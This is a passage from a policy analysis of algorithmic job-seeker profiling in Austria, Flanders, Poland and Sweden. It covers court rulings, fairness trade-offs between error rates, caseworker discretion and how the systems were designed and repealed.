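Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), writing between the last two rulings, used AMAS as a test case for how Article 22 applies to public administration. They weighed the hope of more efficient and objective decisions against the risks to data protection, transparency and fair procedure.

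### Why the last court found that caseworkers decided

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban again on 1 September 2025, this time after examining in detail how caseworkers would use a score. PPC Land reports that the court found their role substantial and the score only one source of information.

The court gave weight to the fact that a caseworker always interviewed the client before assessing their chances. AMS had trained its caseworkers to consider factors outside the model, such as debts, housing, motivation and the details of a person's qualifications. AMAS recorded education on a three-point scale, so a caseworker who knew what someone had studied had information that the model did not use. According to the court, caseworkers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the computed value in individual cases.

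Caseworkers could see an explanation of why AMAS had put someone in a group. If they changed the group, the system could not change it back. AMS tracked these changes to notice caseworkers who accepted every score. Each regional office had an ombudsman for complaints and an AMAS representative whom caseworkers could ask to check a doubtful result.

The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendations even when they are free to reject them. The court found no indication that caseworkers would do so, given the guidelines and controls. Article 22 applies only if all three of its conditions are met, so this finding was enough to decide the case for AMS.

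The finding is convincing about the rules, but less so about what caseworkers did in practice. The safeguards show that caseworkers could disagree with AMAS, but not how often they did, or whether those with 20 minutes per client disagreed less than those with an hour. AMS's tracking of changes during the trial would have been the best evidence, especially if it had included the nationality and gender of the clients whose groups caseworkers changed. AMS says it had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, which may have included those records.

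The case also did not decide whether AMAS treated women or foreign nationals unfairly. Article 22 concerns who makes a decision and how. A caseworker who carefully considers each client and agrees with every low score complies with Article 22, even if refugees make up most of the low-scoring group.

### A win without a system

After the ruling, Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, ruled out reviving the system because too much time had passed. He said that deleting the data and the software had destroyed almost all of an investment of about 2.5 million euros, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report. The deletion also explains why the system did not return after AMS's first victory, in December 2020.

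Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in the EU agency's database of rulings on algorithms at work, gives a different impression by describing the judgment as supporting the "continued use" of AMAS. The judgment would have allowed AMS to use the system, but AMS no longer had it. Kopf's statement is the better evidence, since he runs the service.

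The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though Eurofound notes that the data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) could still file an extraordinary one. There is no sign that it did. The authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (March 2026), does not list an AMAS case among its selected court decisions, but this is weak evidence because the list is selective and might not include a pending appeal. VOL.AT describes the dispute as finally decided.

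Kopf said that anyone building such a system today would probably use AI instead of regression. AMS was in contact with other European employment services and was continuing its own research.

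## Flanders: false alarms among job seekers of foreign origin

VDAB, the Flemish public employment service, has used a scoring model called Next Steps in its daily work since October 2018. The model, a random forest built by VDAB's innovation lab, estimates a person's chance of finding work within six months, so a low score means a high risk. The scores are roughly right on average. Of the people who registered in 2016 with a score between 40% and 50%, 43% had left for a job six months later, as had 64% of those with a score between 60% and 70%, according to *Wat het beleid aanbiedt aan wie* (Desiere, Van Landeghem and Struyven, 2018). The model's ROC-AUC of about 0.76 is close to that of the best German models.

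The inputs to VDAB's profiling model include past unemployment, work experience, schooling, languages, preferred jobs and regions, age, and activity on VDAB's online platform, such as updating a CV. This list, from *The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence* (Struyven, 2020), does not include gender, nationality or origin. Early slides by Klewais, VDAB's data analytics manager, list sex and nationality, so VDAB apparently dropped them during development. It kept age and languages, and languages are a proxy for origin.

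VDAB introduced the score to decide whom to contact first. Under its 2018 strategy, it aimed to reach and screen every new job seeker within six weeks, starting with those at high risk, so being flagged mainly meant hearing from VDAB sooner. Desiere and colleagues write in their OECD working paper that the model was meant to assist caseworkers, not to decide for them.

### The model against a simple rule

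Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, examined whether the model treats people of foreign origin worse than older ways of sorting job seekers do. They had the January 2018 version's scores for all 288,765 people who registered in 2016, and knew who had found, within six months, a job lasting at least 28 days. About 65,000 had a migration background.

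They compared three ways of flagging the same share of people, 33.8%. One was a lottery, one was a fixed rule that flagged everyone with little schooling, and one flagged everyone with a score below 45%. The table gives the results from Struyven's slides. The last two rows are calculated from those results and from the share of each group that found no work, which was 45% for people of Belgian origin and 63% for people of foreign origin.

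| | Lottery | Low-schooling rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 50.2% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| False positive rate, Belgian origin | 34.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| False positive rate, foreign origin | 34.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.63 |
| False negative rate, Belgian origin | 66% | 62% | 59% |
| False negative rate, foreign origin | 66% | 52% | 31% |

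The model classified about 23,000 more people correctly than the low-schooling rule did. But among people who found work, those of foreign origin were 2.6 times as likely to have been flagged as those of Belgian origin. Desiere and Struyven refer to this ratio as discrimination. They consider a model fair if its false positive rate is the same in every group, a standard known as predictive equality. They chose this standard partly because it does not depend on existing inequalities in the historical data.

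By this standard, replacing the rule with the model made discrimination worse. However, the model wrongly flagged a smaller share of the people of foreign origin who were about to find work, 39% instead of 43%. The ratio rose only because the rate for people of Belgian origin fell more, from 23% to 15%.

The model wrongly flagged more people of foreign origin than the lottery did, but less than half as many people of Belgian origin. So only people of Belgian origin, who already had better prospects, had fewer false alarms. However, the model also missed far fewer people of foreign origin who found no work.

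In the OECD paper, Desiere and colleagues write that more accurate models produce less of this kind of discrimination. A perfect model would have no errors to distribute unevenly, but the Flemish figures show that a more accurate method can still have a higher ratio. According to the 2018 report, the pattern also holds for older job seekers and those with little schooling. It should also hold for people with serious medical or psychiatric problems, because any group with below-average chances of finding work will have more of its members who do find work flagged.

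### What a stricter cut-off does

Desiere and Struyven describe a trade-off between accuracy and equity and developed a graph that shows both for every possible cut-off. With a very low cut-off, the model flags few people, most of them of foreign origin, so the ratio is high. Accuracy is low because the model misses most of the people who will not find work. With a very high cut-off, the model flags nearly everyone, so the ratio approaches 1, but accuracy falls again.

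A service could choose a cut-off between these extremes that makes the model as accurate as the low-schooling rule but less discriminatory, or as discriminatory but more accurate.

The 2018 report gives head counts for a cut-off of 50%, which allows a comparison with 45%. When the cut-off rises from 45% to 50%, accuracy stays at about 66% and the ratio falls from 2.6 to 2.2, so there is no trade-off between the two in this range. The higher cut-off requires more capacity, because the model flags 43% of job seekers instead of 34%, or about 27,000 more people a year.

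The lower ratio is also a doubtful improvement. The false positive rate rises from 15% to 23% for people of Belgian origin and from 39% to 51% for people of foreign origin, so the gap between them grows from 24 to 28 percentage points even though the ratio falls. A service that used the ratio as its only measure of fairness could appear fairer by wrongly flagging more people in both groups.

### One score, two verdicts

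The table converts the same head counts to 1,000 people in each group, with everyone who scored 50% or less flagged. It shows how much the verdict depends on which error one counts.

| Per 1,000 job seekers, 2016 | Without migration background | With migration background |
|---|---|---|
| No work, flagged | 236 | 490 |
| No work, missed | 215 | 141 |
| Found work, flagged | 124 | 187 |
| Found work, not flagged | 425 | 182 |
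| False positive rate | 124 of 549 (23%) | 187 of 369 (51%) |
| False negative rate | 215 of 451 (48%) | 141 of 631 (22%) |

The model flagged half of the people with a migration background who found work, so it is unfair to them in terms of false positives. However, its false negatives favour them, because it failed to flag 22% of those who found no work, compared with 48% among other job seekers who found no work.

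A third measure, precision, differs little between the groups. Of the people the model flagged, 72% of those with a migration background and 66% of the others found no work, so a flag was slightly more reliable for people with a migration background. Job seekers with a migration background had an average score of 41%, and 37% of them were in work after seven months. For other job seekers, the figures were 56% and 55%. The scores and outcomes refer to slightly different dates, but there is no sign that the model was too pessimistic about people with a migration background.

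The gap in false positives arises mostly because the two groups have different base rates. If *p* is the share of a group that finds no work, the false positive rate equals

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall.

The first term is 1.71 for people with a migration background and 0.82 for others. Even if precision and recall were identical in both groups, the false positive rate would be 2.1 times as high for people with a migration background. The actual ratio at this cut-off was 2.2.

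VDAB could equalise the false positive rates only by accepting a difference elsewhere. A lower cut-off for people with a migration background would flag fewer of them by mistake but miss more of those who need help. With a higher cut-off for everyone else, VDAB would contact many more people who are about to find work.

This is why Desiere and Struyven call the trade-off inherent to profiling. The arithmetic supports their claim as long as the groups differ in their chances of finding work and no model predicts perfectly, but it does not show that false positives are the error that matters.

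### Is a flag a help or a burden?

Suppose a bookkeeper who moved to Antwerp from Morocco registers with VDAB, gets a score of 40% and finds a job after ten weeks. The model was wrong about her. If its mistake led a counsellor to phone her in her second week instead of her sixth and offer to look at her CV, she lost very little and may have found the job sooner. A man born in Ghent with a score of 60% who is still unemployed a year later has more reason to complain, because VDAB called him later than it called her.

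On this view, the comparison should be of false negatives, and job seekers without a migration background are the disadvantaged group. Lowering the cut-off for people of foreign origin to equalise false positives would take early calls away from the group that more often needs them. In the OECD paper, Desiere and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that a flag can amount to "positive" discrimination when it gives access to services that others do not get.

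False positives still do harm when counsellors can make only so many calls, because each call to someone who would have found work anyway delays a call to someone else. But this harm has little to do with origin. At the 50% cut-off, the model wrongly flagged 39,875 people, and 27,690 of them had no migration background.

There is also evidence that too little contact was the bigger problem in Flanders before the model. Of the people who registered in 2016, between 14% and 24% had neither joined a programme nor left unemployment within a year, depending on whether leaving for reasons other than work counts as an exit. The people the authorities failed to reach mainly had poor prospects. In the 2018 report, Desiere and colleagues recommended that VDAB contact people as soon as they take themselves off the register without a job.

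The argument changes if the call is compulsory or leads to obligations. Employment services also check whether people who receive benefits are looking for work, and Struyven points out that it matters whether a flag brings support or monitoring. If the bookkeeper has to attend appointments during working hours, or risks her benefit by missing one, the flag is a burden. VDAB would then impose this burden on half of the people with a migration background who were about to find work, and on fewer than a quarter of the others who were. The 2018 report concludes that job seekers with a migration background could rightly feel targeted if VDAB invited everyone at high risk to an interview, and that other job seekers who find no work could rightly feel that VDAB was slower to support them.

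A flag can also do harm when it carries no formal obligation. A counsellor who sees a low score before the first conversation may suggest a cleaning job to someone who could go back to bookkeeping. The Flemish studies compared scores with later employment, so they do not show how often this happens or how people felt about being called. The trade-off Desiere and Struyven describe is therefore a good guide if a flag brings duties or stigma, but if it brings only a welcome phone call, false alarms mostly mean wasted calls.

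### How VDAB uses the score now

The score seems to have less influence on who gets support than the 2018 strategy suggests. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, compared selection into counselling in Flanders by the algorithm, by counsellors and by job seekers themselves. The algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the people in their sample. Counsellors also appeared to know things about a person's prospects that the score did not capture. The replication files (Ernst, Spinnewijn and Mueller, 2024) cover 2020 to 2023, so these findings describe the system in use after the first version that Desiere and Struyven studied. If the algorithm selects few people, its uneven false positives affect few people. Counsellors may also make uneven errors, which are harder to measure.

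VDAB also uses the model to describe its clients as a whole. It estimated that only 18% of unemployed job seekers had a better than even chance of finding work within six months, and that 56% had a chance below 35%, as Belga reported in *Less than one-fifth of Flemish unemployed have a good chance of finding*. *Unemployment in Flanders continues to rise* (The Brussels Times, 2025) reports that VDAB classed 120,048 of 214,869 job seekers, again 56%, as far from the labour market at the end of January 2025. A priority group this large gives counsellors little help in deciding whom to call first.

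The consequences of a low score could also change. In June 2026 the news site Drimble reported a call for VDAB to concentrate on matching people to vacancies, except for those who can find work unaided or have other problems to solve first (*VDAB moet ambitie loslaten om iedereen aan het werk te helpen*). This resembles a medium-risk rule. If VDAB adopted it and used the scores to decide who has other problems to solve first, people with wrongly low scores could lose help in finding a job. People of foreign origin get such scores more often, so they would have a strong complaint about false positives even if no one made them attend an appointment.

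### Why the German result points the other way

The German audit found that high-risk rules usually flagged non-Germans too rarely, while the Flemish model flagged people of foreign origin far more often than others. One possible reason is that the Flemish model counts only finding work as success, whereas the German label also counts leaving the register within a year. In Flanders, 18% of people with scores between 10% and 20% had left the register for other reasons after six months, and many of them would have counted as successes in Germany. This may partly explain why the base rates differed so much between groups in Flanders (63% and 45%) and so little in Germany (11% and 13% in 2016). The groups could also matter, since the Flemish study used origin and the German one nationality, and the German group probably included many recent refugees. Only VDAB's model had data on languages. Desiere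 and Struyven also compared false positive rates, while Kern and colleagues compared selection rates and false negative rates. The choice of measure cannot explain the opposite results by itself, since people of foreign origin in Flanders also had a higher selection rate and a lower false negative rate. The outcome and the base rates are more likely causes, and researchers could test this by refitting the German models to predict entry into work within six months.

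## Poland: three profiles and their abolition

In Poland a score determined which kinds of support a person could get at all, whereas in Flanders a low score mainly meant an earlier phone call. From 27 May 2014, local employment offices had to assign every unemployed person one of three "profiles of assistance" soon after registration, and they could offer only the measures that the law listed for that profile. Parliament abolished the profiles in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal found that the scoring lacked a proper basis in statute.

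Before 2014, caseworkers chose measures for each client individually. Most clients had access to almost every measure, whether or not it was likely to help them, according to the Constitutional Tribunal's judgment (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, 2018). The labour ministry wanted offices to spend their money more effectively. According to Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020), it also hoped to identify people who had little interest in a job and had registered to get health insurance or because a social assistance centre required it.

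### How 24 questions became a profile

Caseworkers interviewed each client using a 24-question electronic questionnaire. The computer filled in the first eight answers from registration data, including age, gender, education, disability and time out of work. Clients answered most of the other questions in their own words, and the caseworker matched each reply to a fixed list of answers. The question about obstacles to work had 22 preset answers (Niklas, *Profiling the unemployed*). Another question asked whether the client would choose unemployment or a minimum-wage job.

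The computer converted the answers into points from 0 to 8 on two scales. Twelve questions measured a person's distance from the labour market, eleven measured readiness to work, and the question about obstacles counted on both scales. Little schooling, long unemployment, not looking for work independently and registering to claim social assistance earned the most points. People with few points got profile I, those in the middle profile II, and those with many profile III.

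The score was a sum of points rather than an estimated probability, so nobody could check it against outcomes as researchers did with the German and Flemish scores. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the client data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis. The ministry did test the questionnaire in 2013, on nearly 6,000 people in 24 offices.

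### What each profile opened and closed

| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Active people with good prospects | People who need support | People far from the labour market |
| Share of clients, 2014 to 2016 | Very few | About 70% | About 30% |
| Measures available | Job placement; training, counselling, start-up money and vouchers only in justified cases | Almost every measure in the law | Group counselling and workshops, special programmes, supported employment, work in social cooperatives; vocational counselling only in justified cases |
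| Longest action plan | 180 days | 540 days | 720 days |

Niklas gives similar shares of 2%, 65% and 33%. Flaszyńska reports an average of about 80% for profile II over the whole period. This is hard to reconcile with those figures because she also reports that the share in profile III grew.

Poland had in effect adopted a medium-risk rule, as Austria later planned to do. The profiling system's designers expected people in profile III to need the most support, but those people had no access to most of what the employment offices offered. Flaszyńska's figures from the offices' computer system cover what clients received between 2014 and 2019.

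| Share of all help given within each profile | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to a job | 59% | 44% | 31% |
| Conversations, counselling and information | 30% | 36% | 62% |
| Referral to an internship | 2.1% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| Money to start a business | 5.0% | 3.2% | – |
| Vocational training | 0.4% | 0.5% | – |

The second row adds up six of Flaszyńska's categories, and a dash means that she lists no such help. The help for people in profile III consisted mostly of conversations, and the office could refer them to a job only through a special programme or supported employment. Their biggest loss was probably internships, which made up 12 times as large a share of the help in profile II. Vocational training was rare everywhere, so losing access to it changed less than one would expect from the legal lists.

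The measures reserved for profile III also depended on partners who often did not take part. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that municipalities, and especially their social assistance centres, showed little interest in running them with the employment offices. Most people in profile III were still on the register after their support had ended.

Some people in profile III did not want a job, but others were there for different reasons. In the first half of 2019, 41% of people who registered gave health insurance as their main reason for doing so. The questionnaire had circulated online, and some clients chose answers they knew would put them in profile III so that the office would leave them alone. But one office told Flaszyńska that its clients far from the labour market also included people in poor health, people who had lost confidence and mothers raising children. Another pointed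 out that the profile showed how many people were far from the labour market but not why.

A mother who had not looked for work because she had no childcare would have scored points for not searching, just like someone who did not want a job. The design therefore probably disadvantaged women with care duties, but it is unclear by how much. Gender and disability were both inputs, but neither Flaszyńska's statistics nor the judgment breaks profile III down by gender, disability or care situation.

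### Why caseworkers kept to the computed profile

Caseworkers could assign a different profile from the one the computer suggested, but they had to enter a detailed justification. The ministry's handbook discussed only one reason for doing so, insincere answers from the client.

The Tribunal noted in 2018 that there were no complete, up-to-date figures on how often caseworkers changed the computed profiles. Its best evidence was a 2015 survey of 35 offices by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. In some offices caseworkers changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while in others they almost never did, or did so only if the client asked in writing. Offices with similar numbers of clients differed considerably, so local habits probably mattered more than how well the profiles fitted the clients.

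Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, a sociologist at the University of Warsaw, has evidence that Polish caseworkers relied too much on the algorithm, according to *Human in the loop*, a seminar announcement from the Austrian Academy of Sciences. People often attribute such reliance to a general tendency to trust computers. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, adds that policy, the organisation, professional practice and the technology influence caseworkers' oversight.

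Flaszyńska's account suggests why caseworkers might accept the computer's profile. Staff could earn bonuses if many of their clients found jobs, so they had an incentive to prefer easier clients and little reason to argue for moving a difficult one to profile II. Training had not prepared many of them for difficult conversations, so they read out the questions mechanically. Time may have mattered too, because offices reported in 2020 that lower caseloads allowed longer interviews. Caseworkers also had to explain changing the computer's result, but not accepting it. Some told Flaszyńska's sources that a profile prevented them from helping someone, although they could have changed it.

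Recorded changes also understate caseworkers' influence. Caseworkers chose which preset answer matched a client's words, and which answer took priority when the client gave several. A caseworker who wanted a different profile could therefore select different answers before the computer calculated the points, and no one would have recorded a change.

One client objected to this step. He told his office that the answers in his questionnaire were the employee's, not his own, and refused to cooperate further. The office removed him from the register. In October 2015 an administrative court in Poznań upheld the removal, after examining a recording of the interview and finding that he had persistently refused to answer questions.

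The same court took a different view in September 2016, after an office refused a woman a grant for further study because she was in profile III. The court overturned the refusal, held that profiling must not be automated or rest only on a single standardised questionnaire, and told the office to assess her needs again. The Austrian court that cleared AMAS relied on caseworkers' freedom to depart from a score. Polish caseworkers had that freedom too, but no one reconsidered the woman's profile until the court intervened.

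### What the Tribunal decided

Critics identified the legal problem before the system started. In January 2014, the Panoptykon Foundation (2014) argued that a statute must set out precisely how the state processes citizens' data, and that a ministerial regulation should only add detail. The data protection inspector also raised concerns in parliament. The ministry replied that it was profiling services, not people. Lawmakers then moved the list of measures for each profile into the statute but left the scoring to the minister.

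On 7 December 2016 the human rights commissioner, Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2016), challenged the rules in the Constitutional Tribunal. The commissioner complained that people could not appeal against a profile, and that the statute let the minister decide which data employment offices collected and how they used them.

The Tribunal ruled unanimously on 6 June 2018. It rejected the complaint about appeals because a profile did not itself grant or refuse any particular measure. A client could challenge the profile later by appealing against a decision based on it, as the woman in Poznań had done. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, argue that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. Strictly speaking, clients could still appeal, but they had to apply for something their profile excluded, wait for a refusal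 and then challenge it, which few people would do for an internship.

The Tribunal accepted the complaint about the statute. Under the Polish constitution, only a statute can oblige people to disclose information about themselves, and a statute must set the principles and procedure for collecting it. The employment act stated who took part in profiling, when it happened and what followed from the result, but not what information offices could collect, how answers became points or when a caseworker could change the profile.

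The act's only guidance to the minister was to bear in mind the aim of increasing unemployed people's chances in the labour market. The Tribunal observed that this left open whether the questionnaire could ask about gender, age and disability, or whether the minister could add questions about race, religion or appearance. Parliament agreed in its submission that the provision was unconstitutional, and only the minister defended it. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court later reached the opposite conclusion about Austrian law, accepting a general description of the employment service's task as enough.

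The Tribunal mentioned critics' fears of discrimination when it described the system, but it ruled on the legal basis for the profiles and did not decide whether they discriminated. The commissioner had relied on privacy, control over personal data and the right to appeal, not on the constitution's equality clause.

The discrimination claim comes mainly from campaigners. The Panoptykon Foundation's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016), a summary of its October 2015 report, argues that criteria such as disability and place of residence led to discrimination. This is plausible because the system used some of these characteristics directly and gave people with the most points the narrowest choice of support. To prove it, researchers would need each group's share of profile III and evidence that the measures closed to people in that profile would have helped them.

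On the same day, the Tribunal sent lawmakers a separate list of gaps in the rules (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18*, 2018). People who refused profiling lost their registration as unemployed, which the Tribunal considered disproportionate given how little the rules protected them. The rules did not state how long offices could keep clients' answers or clearly allow clients to request a new profile. The Tribunal also wanted a statute to specify whether caseworkers could correct the computer's result, because a fully automated procedure would need additional safeguards under data protection law.

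### Repeal and what remained

The Tribunal gave lawmakers 12 months from the judgment's publication on 14 June 2018. They could have kept profiling by writing the scoring rules into the statute. Instead, on 26 April 2019, parliament passed the *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o promocji zatrudnienia i instytucjach rynku pracy* (2019), which repealed the profiles from 14 June 2019, when the deadline ran out. Flaszyńska dates the end to 15 June, but the date in the act is 14 June.

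The offices' dissatisfaction helps explain why lawmakers abolished profiling. In a ministry survey of 327 offices in spring 2016, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better, while about a third found it useful. Almost 88% considered the lists of measures for each profile unsuitable. The auditors later found that clients in most of the offices they inspected had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could put them in the wrong profile.

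Since the repeal, offices have been able to offer clients any measure for which those clients meet the ordinary conditions. They must prepare an individual action plan within 60 days of registration, adapt it to the person's needs and contact the person at least every 60 days. In January 2020 Flaszyńska asked all 340 offices whether they could still identify people far from the labour market, and all 317 that replied said they could. However, the offices were judging their own work, and unemployment was low at the time.

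After the profiles were abolished, the ministry kept the questionnaire as an optional aid. It removed the references to profiling and the requirement to calculate a score, but left the formulas for the two scales unchanged to preserve their reliability. Reliability here meant that the questions on a scale gave consistent results, which does not show that the scale predicts who will find work. One office introduced its own letter codes, with A for the former profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III.

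These codes no longer legally restrict what a caseworker can offer. In March 2025 parliament passed a new labour market act to replace the 2004 act under which the profiles had operated, according to the official summary *Ustawa o rynku pracy i służbach zatrudnienia*. There is no clear sign that the government plans another compulsory scoring system.

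## Sweden: profiling for the Rusta och matcha programme

A year after Poland abolished its profiles, Sweden's public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, began using a new statistical tool to help decide who joins Rusta och matcha ("equip and match"). In this programme, private companies and other independent providers help people find work or start studying. The agency still uses the tool, and the Swedish privacy authority opened a review of it in November 2026.

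The agency already had a statistical profiling tool, which it expected caseworkers to use from January 2012 when they registered job seekers (Assadi and Lundin 2014, *Enhetlighet och träffsäkerhet i arbetsmarknadspolitiken*). The new tool came with a larger reform. In January 2019 the governing parties and two others agreed that independent providers should match job seekers to vacancies, and the government then told the agency to test a new service. The trial began on 30 March 2020 in 32 municipalities. *Krom* (Bennmarker, Lundin and colleagues 2021), written for IFAU, the state institute that evaluates labour market policy, covers the trial's first nine months.

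The agency extended the programme to the whole country in 2021. Since 17 April 2023 it has sent all new participants to a revised version, Rusta och matcha 2, according to Arbetsförmedlingen's *Lägesbeskrivning en reformerad arbetsmarknadspolitisk verksamhet* (2023). Most of the research concerns the first version.

### What the tool predicts

The first version used a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through several layers of calculations, which makes it very hard to trace how any one input affects the result. It was trained on 1.1 million records of job seekers from a ten-year period (Berman 2024, *Too Far Away from the Job Market*). The network estimated the probabilities of 14 outcomes for each person. The agency added the probabilities of two outcomes within 180 days, a permanent job and a temporary or part-time job, and treated the sum as the person's chance of finding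 work.

The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match*, a guide for job seekers, lists 16 kinds of data that the tool now uses. They include gender, age, country of birth, a code for disabilities that reduce working capacity, and municipality of residence. The tool also uses the person's education, the occupations they are looking for, their experience in those occupations and the hours they can work. Sweden uses gender and country of birth directly, whereas Flanders left gender, nationality and origin out of its model.

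The current list does not include earlier spells of unemployment, which the first version used. If the list is complete, the tool has to rely more on characteristics such as age and country of birth than a model with a full work history would. The list also leaves out the first version's statistics on the person's postal area, such as its levels of unemployment, income and citizenship.

### Too close to work or too far from it

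The tool compares a person's chance of finding a job with cut-offs and gives one of three results. The table shows what each result led to in the 2020 trial.

| Result | What the agency planned to offer | Could a caseworker decide otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| Too close to the labour market | Limited support, since the person should find work alone | Not without approval from others in the agency |
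| Suitable, at level A, B or C | Up to 12 months with a provider of the person's choice | Yes, by not referring the person |
| Too far from the labour market | More intensive support from the agency itself | Not without approval from others in the agency |

This is a medium-risk rule, like the Austrian one. The agency designed the service for people a provider could get into work or education within a year, and expected people further from work to need more extensive support first, such as preparation for working life. The current guide describes the third result more gently, as a need for "in-depth support" that the agency will look into further.

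The cut-offs depend on how long a person has been registered, so the same job chance counts as further from work the longer someone has been unemployed. The agency set them this way because the developers built the model to score people at registration, but the agency also used it for people who had been on the register for years. In Berman's example, the tool would rate a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has a 40% job chance as too close to the labour market, although by the model's estimate this person will more likely than not still have no job after six months.

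The cut-offs also control how many people join. According to Berman, the agency sets them partly to meet targets for participant numbers, which are linked to its budget. It changed them twice in 2020, on 26 May and 8 December. Before the first change, nobody registered for less than 90 days could start the programme, whatever their score. A job seeker who is told she is "too close" to the labour market may reasonably think the agency has assessed only her prospects, when a different budget could have changed the decision.

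The cut-offs strongly affected who got in. In 2020 the agency profiled about 70% of new registrants when they registered, and the tool rated more than 90% of those profiled as too close to the labour market to join. Among people already registered when the trial started, it rated 37% of those profiled as suitable. Caseworkers were busy with the many people who lost their jobs in the pandemic, so they mostly profiled new registrants, the group the tool mostly turned away. The programme averaged just under 3,000 participants a month, while the agency had planned for 6,500.

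The pandemic probably also made some of these results wrong. A model trained mostly on normal years would predict that a waiter with a steady work history would find a new job quickly, but in April 2020 few restaurants were hiring.

The cut-offs also let in people they should have excluded. Bennmarker and colleagues found that the system dealt poorly with how long people had been registered and sent some long-term unemployed people with very low job chances to the programme. About 40% of participants had been unemployed for more than two years when they started.

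### When caseworkers may depart from the result

Swedish law did not allow the tool to make the decision, so a caseworker always had to. But the agency intended caseworkers to depart from the tool's result only in exceptional cases. A caseworker could change a "yes" to a "no" alone, for example because of a health problem that the tool had missed, but had to ask a special working group in the agency to change a "no" to a "yes". Some caseworkers told the IFAU researchers that they were reluctant to ask because the group rarely made exceptions.

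About 65% of the people rated as suitable started the programme. The main reason the others did not was that caseworkers had departed from the tool's result. They did so more often than caseworkers in the Polish offices, who almost never changed a profile. Some departures were uncontroversial, such as when someone was due to start a job or a course within three months, but others reflected disagreement with the tool. Caseworkers said that they generally followed it but in many cases did not share its assessment.

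Caseworkers could only remove people from the programme, so they could correct the tool when it wrongly included someone but not when it wrongly excluded someone. Several complained that young people needed a provider's help, but they could do little for those whom the tool had rated as too close to the labour market. Staff discretion therefore only made the programme smaller. AMAS passed the Article 22 test in Austria because caseworkers could change a person's group in either direction. In Sweden, a decision to admit someone would pass more easily than a decision to refuse, because caseworkers could overturn only the decision to admit.

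The agency now describes the tool's recommendation as one part of the caseworker's overall assessment, which uses everything the agency knows about the person. It does not explain in its guide whether caseworkers can now refer someone the tool has rated as unsuitable.

### Reasons that do not explain

Job seekers who joined the first version received a letter that gave reasons. The computer wrote the reasons from a template, and the agency told caseworkers not to change them. In a typical letter, the agency explained that it had compared the person's information with statistics and named the four factors that had contributed most, such as "your city of residence". People whom the agency turned down got written reasons only if they asked.

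Berman's analysis of the letters shows that the factors they listed could mislead. The template always put the length of unemployment first, whether or not it had been decisive. The agency chose the other factors with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's results for similar cases and uses that model's weights to explain the prediction. LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction, and it explains only the job chance, not the cut-offs that turn the job chance into a result. In the example of the 50-year-old, age lowers the job chance and so counts towards more support, but the letter would list age as a reason for judging them too close to work.

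A person who learns that her city played a part cannot tell from this whether the agency has the right city on file, whether moving would help, or how far she was from a different result. Berman contrasts this with a letter from the Swedish social insurance agency that stated how many hours the recipient had worked and the limit they had exceeded, so they could check the figure and dispute it.

The unemployment insurance inspectorate (IAF) also concluded, in *Arbetsförmedlingens arbete med handlingsplaner och aktivitetsrapporter 2021 och 2022* (2022), that the agency needed to improve its standard text on Rusta och matcha in the part of each action plan that should describe the person's prospects.

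### How often the tool is right

In tests by the agency, the first version of the tool classified 68% of job seekers correctly. A linear regression, the simplest alternative, reached 66%, and a small decision tree combined with six linear regressions reached 74%. Berman, who reports these figures, argues that the agency could therefore have used a model whose results can be explained without losing accuracy. The combined model may have done better because of how it handled time on the register, which was a known weakness of the tool and the subject of the agency study that tested the combined model.

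The 68% is hard to interpret because all three models had to select a set number of people. Without that limit, rating every job seeker as suitable would have been more accurate than any of the models. By the agency's own measure, then, the tool turned away many people who would have been suitable. A more accurate model could reduce that number only to a limited extent. A larger programme would have helped more, which is consistent with the German research on capacity.

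The agency has since changed the tool and reported an improved version to the government in October 2023 (Arbetsförmedlingen, 2023), so the tool may be more accurate today. In its guide for job seekers, the agency does not mention how often the tool is wrong or what kind of model it uses.

In *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, De Fine Licht, Berman and Carlsson (2024) attribute the choice of an opaque model partly to the organisation. They found that managers lacked a thorough technical understanding of the system and pressure to save money often crowded out ethical concerns. They recommend involving job seekers in decisions about such systems.

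### Foreign-born and disabled job seekers

A fault in the first months of the trial shows how much country of birth and disability could change a result. Until 20 August 2020, the tool used incorrect data on both and treated some people born abroad as Swedish-born, so it overestimated the chances of many of them. Those admitted to the programme by mistake were mostly too far from work to qualify, and others received the wrong level of support. The agency corrected the fault as soon as it discovered it, then looked for the people affected.

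With the correct data, being born abroad or having a disability pushed some people below the lower cut-off and out of the programme. Near the upper cut-off, a lower job chance has the opposite effect, as with the gender coefficient in Austria, and can bring people into the programme. Foreign-born job seekers could therefore gain or lose overall.

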